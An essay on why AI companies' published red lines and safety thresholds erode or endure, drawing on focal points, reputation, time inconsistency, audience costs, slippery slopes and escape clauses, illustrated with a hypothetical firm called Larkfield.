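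This evidence has limits. The defence website War on the Rocks points out that most of these seizures since 1945 have involved small islands or rugged, thinly populated land. A government might give up such places because they are worth little, however clear the border was. The two-thirds figure also can't show how often clear borders deterred anyone, because a list of land grabs leaves out the borders that nobody crossed. Finally, full salami tactics, in which one state repeatedly takes land from another, are rare in peacetime. Altman's data contain only a few similar cases, including Germany's expansion in the 1930s.

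In 2017 Altman and another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, applied the theory to governments that try to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. They look for four weaknesses in a red line. It may be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish it from nearby alternatives, like a limit on how many kilograms of enriched uranium a country may hold. It may be imprecise, so that people can disagree about where it is. *A Redline for Iran?*, by Brewer and Miller, quotes an American envoy who warned in 2021 that the United States would act if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort", a phrase that sets no clear limit. A line may be incomplete, leaving another route open, as when a government concentrates on stopping plutonium production and neglects uranium enrichment. It may also be unverifiable, which is a risk with limits on enrichment because a country can hide a small plant.

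Each of these weaknesses is a matter of degree, and fixing one may make another worse. Altman and Miller also warn that when somebody violates a weak line, the weakness is not necessarily the cause. A government may have wanted a bomb badly enough to cross any line.

Announcing a line clearly is not enough either. In slides for the research company NSI (2018), Altman wrote that a clear declared policy "is no panacea" and that tripwires often work better. A tripwire is a small force that an attacker cannot get past without fighting it, like the Western troops in West Berlin. In *When Redlines Fail* (2022), Altman and Powers add that an opponent can ignore an announced line, although they do not think governments should give up red lines altogether. An AI company's published policy is also only a declaration unless breaking it has consequences.

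### Salience and precision

Two of the weaknesses on Altman and Miller's list, arbitrariness and imprecision, are easy to confuse. A line is salient if it stands out from the alternatives, and precise if people can tell which side of it something falls on. Larkfield's limit of eight passed tests is precise because nobody can dispute the count, but it isn't salient, since seven or nine would have done about as well. "No weapons work" is salient because most people see an important difference between making weapons and not making them. It still isn't precise, because Larkfield's staff could argue for weeks about whether it covers software that schedules repairs to fighter jets.

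These two lines will probably erode in different ways. Managers who dislike the limit of eight can replace it with nine, and the change will look small. Deleting "no weapons work" would embarrass them, so they are more likely to keep the words and argue about what counts as a weapon. A flat ban on selling face recognition to police is better protected than either line because it is salient and precise.

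Adding a qualifier can make a red line a much less obvious stopping point, because the company and its customers can then negotiate how much of an activity to allow instead of whether to allow any. If a company bans "mass" surveillance, a customer can ask how many people must be watched before it counts as mass surveillance. If it bans "fully" autonomous weapons, the customer can ask how much a human has to do before a weapon stops being fully autonomous. Both qualifiers appear in the lines that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon.

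One of Schelling's experiments suggests that extra detail can weaken a focal point. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without talking, and most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most players went back to splitting the tax equally. He noted that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can use this effect, and advised such a person to "find multiple definitions for all the terms". A customer who wants Larkfield's help with surveillance could start by asking for definitions of "mass", "domestic" and "surveillance".

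Companies have good reasons for using qualifiers. A ban on all surveillance would stop a bank from watching its accounts for fraud, which few people object to. Removing the word "mass" would therefore lose the company more business and give more customers a reason to want the ban gone. A company may do better to look for another difference in kind within the category. Larkfield could, for example, refuse to help a government track anyone without a court warrant. A warrant either exists or it doesn't, and people outside the company already know what one is. This line would still allow a lot of tracking in a country whose courts grant warrants freely.

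### Reputation when something unforeseen happens

The economist David Kreps gives a related argument for simple principles in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). A firm can't write a contract that covers everything that might happen, so its employees and customers have to trust it to behave decently when something unforeseen happens. They trust it more readily if it has a good reputation to lose.

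Kreps shows how a firm's name can keep even a short-term owner honest. In his model, summarised in the study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2010), a seller buys the name and trades under it for one period. He can then sell it for what he paid, unless he has abused it and made it worthless. If the name is worth 100, he would not cheat a customer to gain 30, though he might to gain 150.

This only works if people can tell whether the seller has abused the name. That is difficult after an unforeseen event, because nobody agreed beforehand on what decent behaviour would be. Kreps concludes that a firm needs a principle simple enough that outsiders can see how it applies to a new situation and check whether the firm followed it. He treats such principles as focal points and as a large part of what people mean by corporate culture. He also accepts that a firm may have to follow its principle even where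 doing so achieves nothing, because exceptions would make the principle harder for outsiders to identify.

AI companies often have to deal with abilities they did not foresee. Suppose that Larkfield has banned the sale of face recognition to police, and its engineers then discover that the model can recognise people by the way they walk. The ban is salient and precise, but it does not cover this ability. A promise never to help the police identify people would have made it clear to everyone what Larkfield ought to do, whereas a promise to behave responsibly would not.

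However, the broader promise would also stop Larkfield from helping the police identify an unconscious accident victim. By Kreps's reasoning, the company should probably refuse even then, which its staff may find very hard to defend. An exception for accident victims would be humane, but customers would soon propose others, and outsiders would find it harder to predict which ones Larkfield would grant.

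### Obvious lines in the wrong place

A stopping point can be obvious and still come too late. A nuclear test is a very conspicuous red line, but a country can build a bomb without testing one. Brewer and Miller quote President Joe Biden's promise in June 2021 that Iran would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch". That line is also clear, but Iran could do nearly all the work of making a weapon without crossing it. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that the United States and its allies misjudged suspect nuclear programmes because they preferred tangible indicators, and that they at first worried too much about where to set a red line for Iran. In his view, participants in Cold War debates had made a similar mistake by counting weapons and loopholes without paying enough attention to what the Soviet Union wanted.

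For an AI company, the most obvious stopping point is the public release of a model, because outsiders can easily see whether it has happened. But the company's own staff may use a model for months before its release, and thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model. A promise not to release a dangerous model does nothing about either risk. A line drawn earlier might do more good, but outsiders would be less likely to notice if the company crossed it.

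Capability thresholds generally have this difficulty, so Schelling's argument is a better guide to use restrictions than to thresholds. A company can refuse a whole category of customers or uses, but a model's abilities tend to improve by degrees. The equivalent of "no gas" would be a model that can't help with weapons at all, but any model with extensive knowledge of chemistry can help a little. The company has to permit some dangerous ability and then explain why it won't permit slightly more.

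Companies can try to create a focal point where none exists. Schelling describes a department store that puts up a sign telling customers who lose each other to meet at the information booth. The customers will probably go there even if another place would suit them better, because the sign is the only suggestion they share. OpenAI's labels "High" and "Critical" might work similarly if employees, journalists and officials all come to expect a company to act when a model reaches one. But the company that chose a level can also redefine it, as Anthropic did in July 2026 with its threshold for automated research.

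## The view that public promises bind because breaking them is costly

The third explanation of why some red lines last is that a company that can redefine its own thresholds may still hesitate to do so if people it depends on are watching. Political scientists call the penalty a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment an audience cost. Whether it protects a red line depends on how it compares with what the company would gain by breaking its word.

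### Why a sincere promise can fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can make a good plan and later find it better to abandon it, even though its goals haven't changed. This problem is called time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams or levees there, and people who believed it would live somewhere else. But people can see that once the houses exist, the government will think them worth protecting, so they build there, and army engineers then build the levees. Patents raise a similar problem. A government encourages inventors by promising them a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could use it freely. A government that decided each case on its merits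 would cancel the patent, and people would stop investing in inventions.

Kydland and Prescott also apply the idea to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ is a positive constant. Suppose that u* is 5% and λ is 0.5. If people expect no inflation and the government creates 4%, unemployment drops to 3%, so the government is tempted to create inflation. But people who understand this temptation will expect inflation from the start. If they expect 4% and get 4%, unemployment stays at 5%, and the country has inflation without any reduction in unemployment. It would have done better under a government that had to keep prices stable.

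This happens even though the government in the model considers the whole future every time it decides. By the time it decides, people have already acted on their expectations of that decision, so the government has no reason to consider how those expectations affected what they did.

Larkfield could run into the same problem. Suppose it promises to hold back dangerous models. Researchers who worry about safety take jobs there, and legislators decide that they can wait before regulating. Two years later such a model is ready, the researchers have settled in and the legislators have moved on. Larkfield has already had most of the benefit of its promise, and keeping it now mainly means losing sales. Its managers may be tempted to break it even if they are no greedier than before. If the researchers and legislators see this coming, they will discount the promise from the beginning, which is bad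 for Larkfield even if it was sincere. It may therefore want to ensure that it would lose a lot by breaking the promise.

### Ulysses and his crew

A precommitment is a step that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. The usual example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would make him steer his ship to destruction. He had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and when he later ordered them to untie him, they refused. Ulysses knew that his wants would change for a while, unlike Kydland and Prescott's government, which wants the same things throughout. An AI company may have to plan for both problems, since its situation will change and its leaders may also come to care more about revenue.

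The social theorist Jon Elster made the story famous among political scientists with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), which suggested that some democratic institutions are ways for a society to bind itself, as Ulysses did. He largely withdrew this claim in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). His friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had objected that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thought this was too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. He pointed out that Ulysses had also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

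*Ulises revisitado*, Elster's essay on the same change of mind, gives an example from the French Revolution. In 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting. The assembly remembered this when it wrote the constitution of 1791, which barred the king from bringing regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The king had no say, so this was not self-binding. Elster also imagines a 51% majority that favours property rights but expects to lose its majority soon. If it writes those rights into a constitution that only a 67% vote can change, it is binding its opponents.

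The same question applies to a company's red line. Founders who write one may mainly want to restrain a future chief executive or an eager sales department. A company may also hope that its promise will become an industry norm that hurts rivals more than it hurts the company. Such a line could still do good, but outsiders would learn little from its survival about the company's willingness to give something up.

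Elster also doubts that a society can find an outsider to hold it to its commitments. A person who inherits a fortune and is afraid of wasting it can buy a certificate that nobody will cash for a year. A society has no such outsider, except perhaps an international body like the International Monetary Fund, and it can usually amend its constitution or ignore it. A company is better placed because it can turn to courts, governments and independent trustees, but it has to give one of them some actual power, which publishing a promise does not do.

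Elster also quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who thought the crew were obeying Ulysses when they refused to untie him, since they were carrying out his original order. Spinoza thought kings did something similar when they told judges to ignore any royal command that broke established law. Staff who assess a company's models might see their job this way, but their position is often weak. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group.

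In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the crew know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. This is fairly easy for the crew, because Circe warned Ulysses about the Sirens' song in advance. It is much harder at an AI company. A chief executive who wants to loosen a threshold may be giving in to the temptation it was meant to guard against, or may have learned that the company put the threshold in the wrong place. Employees who always side with the earlier decision will sometimes enforce a mistake.

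### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways a national leader can make a commitment believable. Leaders tie their hands by creating audience costs that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs by paying something up front, as when they mobilise troops.

If Larkfield spends 40 on a safety laboratory, it has sunk a cost. Job applicants may conclude that it takes safety seriously, since a company that didn't care would have kept the money. But when the managers later decide whether to release a dangerous model, the 40 is gone whatever they choose. Larkfield could instead sign a contract to forfeit 40 if it releases such a model. It would then pay nothing today and have one more reason to keep its word later. A large safety budget is therefore better evidence of what a company cares about now than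 of what it will do under pressure.

In practice, sinking costs and tying hands overlap. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military actions do both, and spending on safety can also make a promise easier to keep as well as show concern. If Larkfield has already built the secure servers that its threshold requires, it can keep its promise later without a long delay.

Fearon analysed both methods in a mathematical model and found that leaders never bluff with either. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who has made backing down very damaging may have to fight when backing down would have been wiser. An AI company could similarly have to hold back a model that turns out to be harmless. Fearon admitted that the result about bluffing left a puzzle, because its logic does not seem to hold in every real case.

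### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose that Larkfield would gain 100 by secretly crossing one of its red lines, and that exposure would cost it 60 in resignations, lost customers and bad publicity. If its managers care only about money, they will cross the line whenever

gain > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

The table applies this to four situations.

| Gain from crossing | Chance of exposure | Cost if exposed | Expected loss | Result |
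|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 60 | 30 | Larkfield crosses |
| 100 | 90% | 60 | 54 | Larkfield crosses |
| 100 | 90% | 120 | 108 | The line holds |
| 200 | 90% | 120 | 108 | Larkfield crosses |

Better scrutiny raises the chance of exposure from 50% to 90%, but Larkfield still crosses the line because even certain exposure would cost it only 60. A further penalty of 60 on exposure, perhaps under a contract, is enough to deter it. The penalty would not have been enough without the scrutiny, since a 50% chance of losing 120 is an expected cost of only 60. Then the business grows, crossing the line becomes worth 200, and the same penalty no longer deters Larkfield. At a 90% chance of exposure, the total cost would now have to be more than 222.

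A fixed penalty therefore deters less as the stakes rise. When Larkfield first made its promise, crossing the line might have been worth only 40, so an expected loss of 54 would have been enough to deter it. The promise could hold for years and then fail, even though its wording hadn't changed and the audience cared as much as before.

Some penalties grow with the company. A larger company usually has more customers to lose, and in Kreps's model a firm takes better care of a more valuable name. If the cost of exposure had doubled from 120 to 240 along with the gain, the expected loss would have been 216 and Larkfield would still have kept its red line. A contract could make the penalty grow by setting it as a share of revenue. Damage to reputation is less predictable, because customers who have built their own products around Larkfield's AI model may find it harder to leave as the company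 grows.

The table also assumes that Larkfield breaks its promise in secret, but the company could instead announce that it is changing its policy. People might be less angry about that than if they had caught the company lying. If an open change costs 25, Larkfield will prefer it to a secret breach, which has an expected cost of 30 even when the chance of exposure is only 50%. Publicity may therefore do more to stop companies from secretly breaking their red lines than from openly repealing them. Outsiders are better off knowing about a repeal, but they still lose the protection. In February 2026, Anthropic openly changed its commitment to pause.

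Real managers also keep promises because they think it is right, and they cannot calculate any of these figures with confidence. The figures matter most when managers disagree, because those who want to cross the line can cite the money at stake.

### Evidence from international crises

Political scientists have mostly studied audience costs in governments that threaten war. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that these costs exist. Tomz ran experiments within public opinion surveys, asking people to judge hypothetical leaders who had made a threat and then backed down. This method let him change what the leader said while keeping the rest of the story the same, which researchers can't do with historical cases. He found audience costs under a wide range of conditions.

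*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reports that the costs in his results were still high after he took people's own views on policy into account, and were higher if the leader had made a show of force rather than only spoken. People who disapproved tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, damaged credibility or general incompetence. Snyder and Borghard doubt that the public reacts as strongly in real life, because a survey draws attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage may not.

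*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, by Trager and a colleague, points out that Tomz's experiments also did not compare audience costs with the political costs of going to war. The same kind of comparison matters for red lines. Larkfield's managers already know that breaking their promise would bring some penalty, but the line still fails if the gain from breaking it is larger.

In 2009, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz ran similar surveys about an American president. According to Snyder and Borghard, the penalty shrank dramatically if the president could point to new information that made backing down sensible. AI companies learn something new about their models almost every week, so they will almost always have such an explanation.

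Snyder and Borghard then looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They chose the cases the theory should have explained most easily and found hardly any evidence for it.

Their clearest case is the Suez crisis. In October 1956 Britain and France told Egypt to pull its forces back from the Suez Canal within twelve hours and let British and French troops occupy positions along it, or they would use whatever force was necessary. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to credit, and about a week after the ultimatum they accepted a ceasefire, having failed to carry out a clear, public threat.

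The British public did not seem to mind that Britain had stopped. At the start of November, 44% thought it was wrong to take military action and 37% approved. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. In December, 53% said Britain had been right to stop and 34% wanted it to have continued. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, though some hawkish colleagues may have encouraged him to go, and his party increased its majority at the next election. His critics mostly attacked him for making the threat in the first place and for lying to Parliament about his secret plan with Israel.

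A leader who backs down from a threat may lose support for other reasons. President Jimmy Carter threatened Iran with force over the American hostages in Tehran, did little after a failed rescue attempt, and lost the 1980 election. But the public had wanted tougher action before he made the military threats in April. His approval rating rose from 32% to 61% in the first weeks of the crisis, yet by March 60% of people thought he should have done more. Voters may have punished him for his policy rather than for failing to carry out his threats.

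John F. Kennedy does seem to have felt some pressure from his own words during the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 he had warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that the missiles were there, he told his advisers that he should have said "we don't care". But his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the administration had never promised to invade. "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" he asked, and suggested that surveillance and a naval blockade might be enough. Snyder and Borghard note that the public was already hawkish about Cuba and had helped push Kennedy into making the threat.

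They think leaders generally prefer this kind of vagueness. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no threats that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders usually warned of "grave consequences" without naming any. If they later wanted to back down, they could argue that the other side's action was not the kind they had meant, that some minor measure had carried out the threat, or that the real response was still to come. An AI company could easily adapt all three arguments, claiming that its policy does not cover this kind of model, that a minor safeguard satisfies it, or that the full safeguard will follow after release.

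Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues more broadly that governments avoid tying their hands because they fear being drawn into the wrong war. He challenges the common belief, which owes much to Schelling, that states used alliances, small forces abroad and even the risk of accidental escalation to remove their own freedom to back down. He thinks they made flexible commitments that left them a way out. AI companies appear to do the same. Their safety frameworks leave room for revision, and a company with a product to release and several rivals has good reason to want that freedom.

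The historical evidence also has weaknesses. Leaders might avoid exactly those threats that the public would punish them for abandoning, so the largest audience costs would never show up. Snyder and Borghard accept this possibility but reply that some leaders do get caught, and that historians can see what happens to them. They also studied only threats made during a crisis, whereas a red line is a promise made well in advance. And most people are relieved when a leader backs down from a war, but a company that breaks a safety promise exposes the public to more danger, so the public could be less forgiving if it notices.

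Still, one of their findings probably applies to companies. People care more about whether they like a policy than about whether it matches what a leader said earlier. An engineer who objects to weapons work would object to a weapons contract even if Larkfield had never promised to refuse one, and a colleague who likes the contract may not care much about the promise. Publishing a red line gives the first engineer something specific to point to, but it is unlikely to make people object if they didn't already.

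### Who the audience is

Employees are often the audience that can hurt a company most when it breaks a promise. They are the first to know that it has crossed a line, and they can refuse to do the work, resign or tell a journalist. The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number who know. If five people know about a breach and each has an independent 10% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 41%. With twenty people it is about 88%. Larkfield could make any breach more likely to be exposed by showing its test results to more of its staff.

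Employees also have reasons to stay quiet. Many own shares in the company and would benefit from the sale, and those who resign may give up a great deal of money. If the people who care most about a promise resign when the company first breaks it, their departure can do the company serious harm, but it also leaves fewer people who would resign over a later breach.

Customers can leave, but most can't check whether a company skipped a weapons test. A bank that uses Larkfield's model to answer letters will mainly notice whether the letters are any good. It would probably react much more strongly if Larkfield broke a promise about the bank's own data. Some customers will want the company to cross a line, and a large enough one can bring in more revenue than the company loses from those who leave.

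Investors can withhold money and sometimes replace managers. But they share in the profits from a breach, so they have little reason to punish it for its own sake. They are more likely to object if they expect lawsuits or the loss of important staff, so their pressure depends largely on how others respond to the breach.

Regulators can open an investigation or propose a stricter law, and in some places a company can face legal penalties for breaking its published framework. The threat of a new law may give a company a strong incentive to keep its promise if it made the promise partly to avoid one. But officials who want to buy the prohibited service, or who worry about falling behind another country, may reward the company for dropping the promise.

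These groups can press for different things, so a company cannot assume that a public promise will have a large audience cost just because many people read it. The company could strengthen the promise by making it easier for people who care about it to act. For example, Larkfield could let employees keep their shares if they resign over a broken red line. This would remove one of the main reasons for staying quiet, although the company would have to stop people who were leaving anyway from claiming the benefit.

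Larkfield could also deposit money with an outside body and agree to lose it if it released a model above its threshold. Reiter mentions that ancient Greek city-states used hostages in a similar way, sometimes exchanging them when oaths were not enough. Larkfield's managers would probably hesitate, since they might lose the deposit even if they had a good reason to change the threshold. They would also have to agree on who decides whether the company has broken its promise, and the deposit would mean very little if that person worked for Larkfield.

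## The view that exceptions and amendment rules decide

People who would punish a company for abandoning a red line may let a single exception pass, especially a well-justified one, but one exception can make the next more likely. Some people therefore think the line itself matters less than who may suspend or change it, on what grounds and how easily. They disagree about the best procedure. Some would allow no exceptions, while others expect that if a company has no legitimate way to suspend or change a line, it will abandon the line the first time keeping it hurts too much.

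### How one exception leads to another

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, asked how one decision can make other people more likely to make a later one that supporters of the first oppose. In his view, this depends mainly on whether the people making the second decision will want to stop where the first group stopped, and being able to tell the two decisions apart doesn't help much. At a company, the managers who grant the first exception may have left by the time others grant the tenth.

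A first step can make the second one cheaper. Volokh imagines a city considering street cameras. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each group that wants cameras, 30% think they cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails, but plain cameras get 56% and pass. Once the cameras are installed, their cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60%. The same could happen at Larkfield if it built secure servers so that a navy could translate its manuals. Letting the navy use those servers to choose targets would then cost almost nothing extra.

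A compromise can also seem unfair. In another of Volokh's examples, a state that funds only public schools considers vouchers for private ones, and any change needs 55% of the vote. Vouchers for all private schools, including religious ones, would get only 50%, but vouchers for secular schools get 60% and pass. Some people who never wanted vouchers think it even worse to exclude religious schools than to include them, so they now vote to extend the scheme, and the extension passes with 60%. Although nobody has changed their mind, the voters who wanted only secular vouchers have helped bring about the result they liked least. If Larkfield lets one police force use face recognition to look for missing children, the next force will ask why its missing children matter less.

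Exceptions can change people's minds too. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the phone numbers a person dialled. When Congress considered similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people on both sides assumed the earlier decision was right and argued about whether the internet was comparable. Volokh thinks this is often reasonable, because people have no time to study every question and so treat existing law as evidence of what experts think is right. He expects the effect to be strongest where a subject is complicated and few people have firm views, as is the case with most capability thresholds. A new employee at Larkfield who learns the company already helps a navy will probably assume somebody thought it through.

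Volokh's voting figures are hypothetical. He presents slippery slopes as a risk that people sometimes have to take, and he also warns that people who fear them too much may reject a sensible first step. His remedy is to block the second step in advance. For example, gun owners might object less to registering their guns if they had a constitutional right to keep them. Larkfield's staff might likewise accept the translation of manuals if the managers had no power to approve targeting.

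### Lapses as evidence

The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed a related idea about personal rules, such as a resolution to stop drinking. Nobody enforces such a rule, but Ainslie argued that it can still work because people treat each choice as a precedent. One drink does little harm, but someone who takes it has reason to expect that he will take the next one too, so he risks much more than one evening's sobriety.

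*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment that supports this. The subjects preferred a smaller sum of money at once to a larger one six days later. The experimenters then told them they would face the same choice again in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days and could choose differently each time. A third switched to waiting for the larger sum. When the experimenters suggested that the first choice was a good guide to the later ones, 46% switched, although the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference.

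Bénabou and Tirole built a mathematical model in which people don't know how strong their will is and cannot fully remember why they acted as they did. They have to judge themselves by their record, so a lapse lowers their confidence and they make less effort next time.

The same reasoning applies to a company that others are judging. Suppose Larkfield's staff think there is a 60% chance that their managers are firm, meaning that they would make an exception only in an emergency. Emergencies happen in 10% of years. Weak managers would make an exception in 60% of years, including every year with an emergency. If the managers make an exception and the staff can't tell why, the chance that the managers are firm falls to

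(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.30 = 20%

If the staff can confirm that there was an emergency, their estimate stays at 60%, because both kinds of manager would have done the same thing.

Bénabou and Tirole similarly conclude that a flexible rule, which allows a lapse when keeping the rule is unusually hard, can last if the person can later check whether it really was that hard. If he can't, the rule breaks down, and he may either give in when he shouldn't or refuse even sensible exceptions for fear of what they would reveal about him. They compare the second result to the behaviour of misers and workaholics. They acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether this kind of reputation with oneself is what holds personal rules together. Companies have an advantage over individuals here because they can write down their reasons at the time, but anyone checking those reasons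 later will need more detail than "exceptional circumstances".

### Normalisation of deviance

Standards can also slip without anybody asking for an exception. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA had known about trouble with the O-rings for years. Engineers had added a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Some engineers warned that the weather was too cold for Challenger's last flight, but they lacked the data to convince the managers.

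The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), rejected the idea that the managers had knowingly broken the rules. She described a "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat departures from their organisation's standards as normal. Reviewers compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard shifted without anyone deciding to change it. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan writes that no one was "playing 'Russian roulette'", since engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. According to the magazine *Astronomy*, NASA staff followed every prescribed procedure.

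Larkfield could repeat this mistake by comparing each new model only with the previous release, and each safe release would seem to support the company's judgment. Still, Vaughan was reconstructing a single disaster after the fact. Organisations also relax some standards because experience has shown them to be too strict, and sociologists rarely write about those cases.

### Ten reasonable exceptions

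Suppose one of Larkfield's red lines is worth 100 to the company, and ten customers ask for exceptions over several years. Each exception would gain the company 8, and the managers estimate that it would reduce the line's value by 5. They approve all ten, believing that each leaves the company 3 better off. But by the tenth exception the line no longer restrains anybody, so Larkfield has lost something worth 100 in exchange for 80.

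The managers mistakenly counted only the direct damage from each exception and ignored its effect on later requests. If they had counted each exception as 10 in damage, a tenth of the line's value, they would have refused them all. That could be too strict, because the first few exceptions may do little harm. For example, the total damage might equal the square of the number of exceptions, which also comes to 100 after ten.

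| Exceptions granted | Total gain | Total damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | +16 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | +15 |
| 8 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | −20 |

On these figures, Larkfield should grant four exceptions and then stop, because the fifth would gain 8 and cost 9. A manager who still thinks an exception costs 5 will grant the fifth anyway. The company could set a limit of four in advance, but the fifth customer will complain that its request is as good as the other four, and may well be right.

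### Lines with no way out

Banning exceptions altogether creates a different risk. If Larkfield then faces a demand it feels unable to refuse, it can only break the line or repeal it. Bénabou and Tirole mention psychologists who found that zero-tolerance rules often backfire on individuals, because someone who slips once may give up trying.

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue for escape clauses, which almost all trade agreements contain. In their model, a government doesn't know how hard its industries will press for protection in future years. Each year it can keep its promise, pay a penalty to suspend part of it under the clause, or break the agreement for good.

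An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose staying in the agreement is worth 60 to a country, and raising its trade barriers for a year would gain it 10 if the year is ordinary and 80 if it is bad.

- If the penalty is 5, the country uses the clause every year and the agreement achieves little.
- If the penalty is 30, the country keeps its promise in ordinary years, uses the clause in a bad year and then returns to the agreement.
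- If the penalty is 100, the clause is useless. In the first bad year the country leaves, because it gains 80 and gives up only 60.

Using an escape clause therefore has to carry some penalty, but a smaller one than abandoning the agreement would. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) note in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* that research at the time emphasised that such clauses can also lead states to make deeper concessions in the first place.

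The history of world trade rules shows that governments use an exception less when it carries a penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. Governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They much preferred antidumping duties, which require no compensation and which a country can impose on imports it says are priced unfairly low. Bown (2002) counts 18 measures under the escape clause from 1987 to 1994 and over 700 antidumping measures. Trade negotiators eventually banned another popular way to avoid the clause and removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of a measure taken under it.

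These figures show that governments choose the easiest exit, but they can't show that agreements with escape clauses last longer. The escape clause also required the strongest proof of injury, which may partly explain why it was unpopular. Rosendorff and Milner offer one case of a system that became too rigid. European countries that had linked their currencies made the exchange rates harder to adjust, and Britain and Italy left the system in 1992, though that crisis had other causes too.

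A company can copy the idea only in part. Countries tolerate each other's use of an escape clause because they may need it themselves one day, and an injured country can insist on compensation. The people whom Larkfield's exceptions put at risk get nothing in return and usually can't demand compensation. A company's written escape clauses, which Anthropic's RSP has included in various forms, are therefore easy to use unless the company adds a deterrent such as delay, publicity or a payment to somebody outside. The company also has to watch for easier ways to avoid the rule. If a formal exception at Larkfield takes two months and a public notice, managers will be tempted to call the same decision a "clarification".

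### How long constitutions last

Constitutions provide broader evidence on whether a text should be hard to change. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, assembled data on when national constitutions began and ended and what they contained. They treat ambition on the part of a country's executive as a principal threat to its constitution, and they found that wars and other crises put constitutions at risk. Only half of constitutions live for more than nineteen years, according to a university summary of their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. (The publisher's description gives nine years, which is probably a misprint.)

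They also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they have above-average levels of inclusion, specificity, and flexibility. Inclusion covers how many people had a part in approving the constitution and how many have a say in political life under it. Specificity is how much detail it contains, and flexibility is how easily people can adjust it by amendment or reinterpretation. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* links endurance to a relatively low threshold for amendment. The United States Constitution is a famous counterexample, since it is short and very hard to amend but has been in force since 1789.

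The argument for flexibility is that people who dislike a constitution will amend it if that is easier than replacing it, and will replace it otherwise.

AI companies can all revise their frameworks easily, but this finding doesn't show that their promises will last. Elkins and his colleagues measured how long whole constitutions last, and a constitution can outlive many of the promises in it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* could survive for fifty years while the company loosened every threshold in it. Amending even a flexible constitution also usually requires agreement among people who compete for power, whereas a company's chief executive often proposes a change to a board that shares the same commercial interests. The finding gives a company with an already flexible framework no reason to make amendment easier still. It is also a correlation, and stable countries may find it easier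 both to agree on amendments and to keep their constitutions.

The results on detail and inclusion may carry over better to companies. A detailed framework gives employees more to point to when managers depart from it, and people who helped write a promise may be more willing to defend it. The emphasis on executive ambition also fits companies whose chief executives help decide on changes to the framework.

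### Devices for exceptions and amendments

A public log would list every exception a company has made, with its date and reason, so anyone considering a tenth exception would see the other nine. Bénabou and Tirole show that keeping a diary can help a person stick to a rule, and they cite Ainslie's observation that patients lapse less often when they record their behaviour. People who have lapsed would rather not write it down, but in the model a blank page reveals the lapse because people always record their successes. Larkfield could apply this by announcing every quarter that it had granted no exceptions, so that people would notice if an announcement was missing. A log would have helped NASA less, because its staff did not think they were making exceptions. Anthropic publishes a change log for its RSP, and OpenAI promises to give reasons for material changes to its *Frontier Governance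 Framework*. Both cover changes to the text, so they can miss a generous interpretation of unchanged text.

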